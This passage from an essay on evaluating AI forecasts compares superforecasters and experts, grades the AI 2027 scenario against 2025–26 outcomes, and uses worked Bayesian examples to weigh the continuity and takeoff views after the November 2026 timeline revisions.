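In this tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and on AI they were less accurate. This weakens the popular argument that we should doubt AI will bring catastrophe because superforecasters are the best forecasters available and mostly doubt it.

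More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he has, that evidence will favour the experts by nine to one.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks more questions about AI and its effects. According to Mogensen and Stockton, 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters predict what will happen in six months, a year and five years. They forecast test scores, whether companies will report hiring fewer people because of AI, and whether AI will be able to plan a real event. Cotra likes the design because people explain the worldview behind their forecasts before anyone knows who was right. The panel could show whether the people who forecast best over six months also expect something different from the other participants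 over five years. The five-year results matter most for the dispute, but they are still years away.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 team has graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

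| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (a programming test), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | A rising curve | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Largest training run | Grows | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026 |
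| Lag of Chinese models, mid-2026 | About six months | About four months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August |
| Public attention to AI | Rises | No rise in the chosen survey |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace to adjust their dates. The scenario's takeoff lasts from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after

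21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months

which is December 2027, and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation can push back the date of the takeoff but cannot show that it won't happen. Colin could accept every grade in the table and still think that the last part of the story will not happen. A commenter on Second Thoughts similarly argued that AI 2027 contains two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a massive break afterwards, and that the first does not imply the second.

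Colin would also have predicted many of the successes. The scenario predicted that AI assistants in mid-2025 would be able to order a burrito but would struggle to find regular users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably mark this as correct. This success is not evidence for the discontinuity view, because the continuity view also implies unreliable products that spread slowly. Counting shared successes as evidence for one view is probably the most common mistake in reading a forecasting record.

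Running behind schedule isn't much of a failure for the AI 2027 scenario either. When it came out, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies that the team saw about a four in five chance of events moving more slowly.

The grade most relevant to the dispute, for how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% in February. The essay on Second Thoughts presented this as a serious shortfall. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that it mostly reflected a change in their estimate of the starting point, because they had come to think that AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time. Kokotajlo said the trend line had about the slope they expected but was lower throughout. This is a fair defence of their growth forecast, but it also means they misjudged how much AI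 was already helping researchers when they wrote the scenario.

Grades can depend heavily on the measure. On METR's tests, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing on schedule. But Naam compared the scenario with the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI, and found that it implied task lengths more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. AI 2027 did well at forecasting a test and badly at forecasting the work that many readers took the test to represent. (The team had also published a graph of task length that contained an error. Measured against that curve, the pace was 66%.)

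The August grading shows how hard it is to judge one's own forecasts. Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, one of which was the low SWE-bench score. They called their forecast of public attention their biggest error, but wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to them to be much more on people's minds. A reader objected that this impression came from the kind of people they meet. One of the team then suggested that perhaps they should have left the category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

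That argument is sound, and the team made both the error and the omissions public. But nobody proposed dropping the category until the forecast failed, and dropping it would have brought their predicted dates closer. Someone who removes failures for good reasons but never looks for equally good reasons to remove successes will have a flattering record. The reader suggested keeping the category and grading it separately from the forecasts of AI's abilities.

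### Two individual records

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay describing the following five years. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting the rapid growth of chatbots and the use of step-by-step reasoning more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The essay was less accurate about AI's effects on society, and Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

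This is roughly the pattern Colin would expect, with the technology arriving on time and society changing less than predicted. AI 2027 also did worse on politics and public opinion than on coding. Revenue is a counterexample because it depends on people adopting AI, yet in late 2025 it was slightly ahead of the scenario.

Records like this are easy to overrate. If an essay makes 40 surprising claims, each with a 25% chance of coming true, about ten will come true, and readers who remember only those ten will think the author is unusually good at forecasting. To check whether the author did better than chance, someone has to list all the claims and estimate how likely each seemed at the time. The 2021 essay forecast several things that few others did, so its record is probably better than luck, but scoring only the memorable predictions cannot show by how much.

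Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to judge because she gave probabilities in January. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. She scored the forecasts in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
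|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | No |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | No |
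| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of the year:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By mid-August two or three had, and two more were debatable. That is a good record so far, though the forecasts were slightly cautious. Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. She called the journal forecast beaten "in spirit", though several people told her that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper.

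According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra also came third in a contest to forecast AI's progress during 2025. She thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Her contest result is weak support for that view, because it may partly reflect luck and her good forecasts were of progress before any takeoff. Cotra herself writes that even though the early milestones came sooner than she expected, she should not mechanically raise her probability of the most extreme outcomes. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

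### The joint forecasts after a year

In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, both teams expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year later, this looks wrong for mathematics. The open questions on Cotra's list had been solved by August. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported and independent mathematicians confirmed followed in November. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, recounts that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation.

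A defender of the forecast could say that the discovery was not independent, because a mathematician was working with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, or that mathematics is not science, because nobody has to run an experiment. Bauschard's example from physics, a proposal about quantum gravity, came from a physicist who had spent months working with GPT-6 Astra. The forecast may therefore hold on a strict reading, but it is hard to believe that either team meant it to allow for results like these.

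The failure need not favour either side. Suppose that in 2025 Dana and Colin both gave a 5% chance that AI would independently settle important mathematical questions by the end of 2026. It did, so the likelihood ratio between them is

0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1

and the odds between their views stay where they were. Yet something happened that both had thought very unlikely, which is a reason to suspect both of their models. To see how much of a reason, we need a third forecaster. Call her Esther, and suppose she gave the event 40%. An observer started out 45% confident in Dana's view, 45% in Colin's and 10% in Esther's. Multiplying each by the probability it gave to the event yields

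| | Confidence before | Chance given to the event | Product | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 45% | 5% | 2.25% | 26% |
| Colin | 45% | 5% | 2.25% | 26% |
| Esther | 10% | 40% | 4% | 47% |

Dana and Colin are still level with each other, but Esther, whom the observer hardly took seriously before, is now well ahead of both.

Esther could hold either of two views about 2040. She might think that AI is approaching the automation of all research much faster than either team supposed, which would put her close to Dana. Or she might be closer to Colin and think that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof at once and AI can practise on millions of problems without interacting with the outside world. The proofs fit both views. If AI made a run of independent discoveries in chemistry or biology, where it has to wait for experiments, that would fit the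 first view much better.

The AI 2027 team may have given this event a higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor did, because it only barely agreed with the joint forecasts for early 2029. Neither team published a probability, but if the figures were 20% and 5%, the results would favour the AI 2027 team by four to one.

Another joint forecast, that AI would regularly fail at mundane tasks, looks more likely to be right. Cotra says she has not heard of a wedding planned entirely by AI, and that she would have if there had been one.

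Nothing has happened yet to refute the forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but one of the two teams no longer believes it.

### The November 2026 revisions

At the time of the joint statement, the dates in the AI 2027 team's forecasts had been getting later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 these were 2030, 2035 and 2033. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project began to move its dates earlier again, and in November it moved them sharply earlier. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes a chart in which every author now expects AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

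The main cause was METR's report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating" AI, which outperforms the best people at virtually every task and is close to strong AGI. They now think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They tried several methods to estimate when the first will arrive.

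| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

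The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on information from one company. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The last method has a further weakness. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 40 out of 1,000 simulated futures would match it. Keeping only those futures is right if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But such a large surprise also suggests that the model is wrong, in which case the matching futures may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match their estimate for May, the predicted date moved later.

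Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. If so, the November shift partly reflects when people started paying attention and is only partly evidence about AI.

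### Sooner or faster?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people then went too far. The objection that matters most for the dispute is that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step. They think an AI that could do all AI research would still need data from the outside world before it could surpass experts in everything else, and METR did not study that.

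Lifland and colleagues' own figures show how much depends on this step. They call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely. Suppose that means 70%, and take 50%, the middle of their range, for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If the second milestone cannot come before the first, the chance that it follows before the year is out is

0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 71%

METR's measurements bear directly on the 70%, which is a timeline forecast, but the 71% is a forecast about takeoff and comes almost entirely from the theory that Dana and Colin disagree about. In August the same team had slightly shortened its timelines but made its model's takeoff somewhat slower, because companies need time to train new models before they can benefit from better methods. Timelines can shorten while takeoff slows, and headlines about "shorter timelines" usually leave out the takeoff forecast.

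Tadepalli also doubts the size of AI's contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a large part of the explanation for the speed-up, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power, which would explain part of the speed-up.

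Tadepalli also tests the claim that each researcher now works seven times as fast, a figure he had used earlier. In a model he borrows from Greenblatt, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models. He converts that to a speed-up of about 1.3. OpenAI's question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the total effect must be larger than 1.3, though it could still be far below seven.

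Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people are quicker to shorten their timelines than to lengthen them. This is a fair criticism of much of the reaction, but less so of the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates later during 2025.

The continuity camp's most relevant answer came in September, before the update, when Narayanan responded to the Anthropic chart that Lifland and colleagues later extended to late 2027. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process. He added that automating a process does not automatically lead to faster progress, nor faster progress to recursive self-improvement, nor recursive self-improvement to an intelligence explosion. METR's measurement two months later was evidence that progress had sped up at one company, but it did not settle whether recursive self-improvement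 or an intelligence explosion would follow.

Narayanan might not accept even that. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. When everyone relies on similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike. By this argument, real progress is visible only in hindsight, so a rising score at Anthropic could overstate it. The argument is plausible for science in general but harder to apply to a company whose product is what the score measures. It would be more persuasive if Narayanan said what score, by what date, would show that AI research had really sped up.

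The AI 2027 team has now supplied such a date for its own view. Suppose Dana adopts the team's new 50% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 and Colin says 1%. If it arrives, the evidence will favour Dana by 50 to one. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Colin by

0.99 ÷ 0.50 = 2

to one. But Lifland and colleagues made their forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development down, and in the same update they call for exactly such a slowdown. If governments or companies agree to one, the forecast will lapse without a score.
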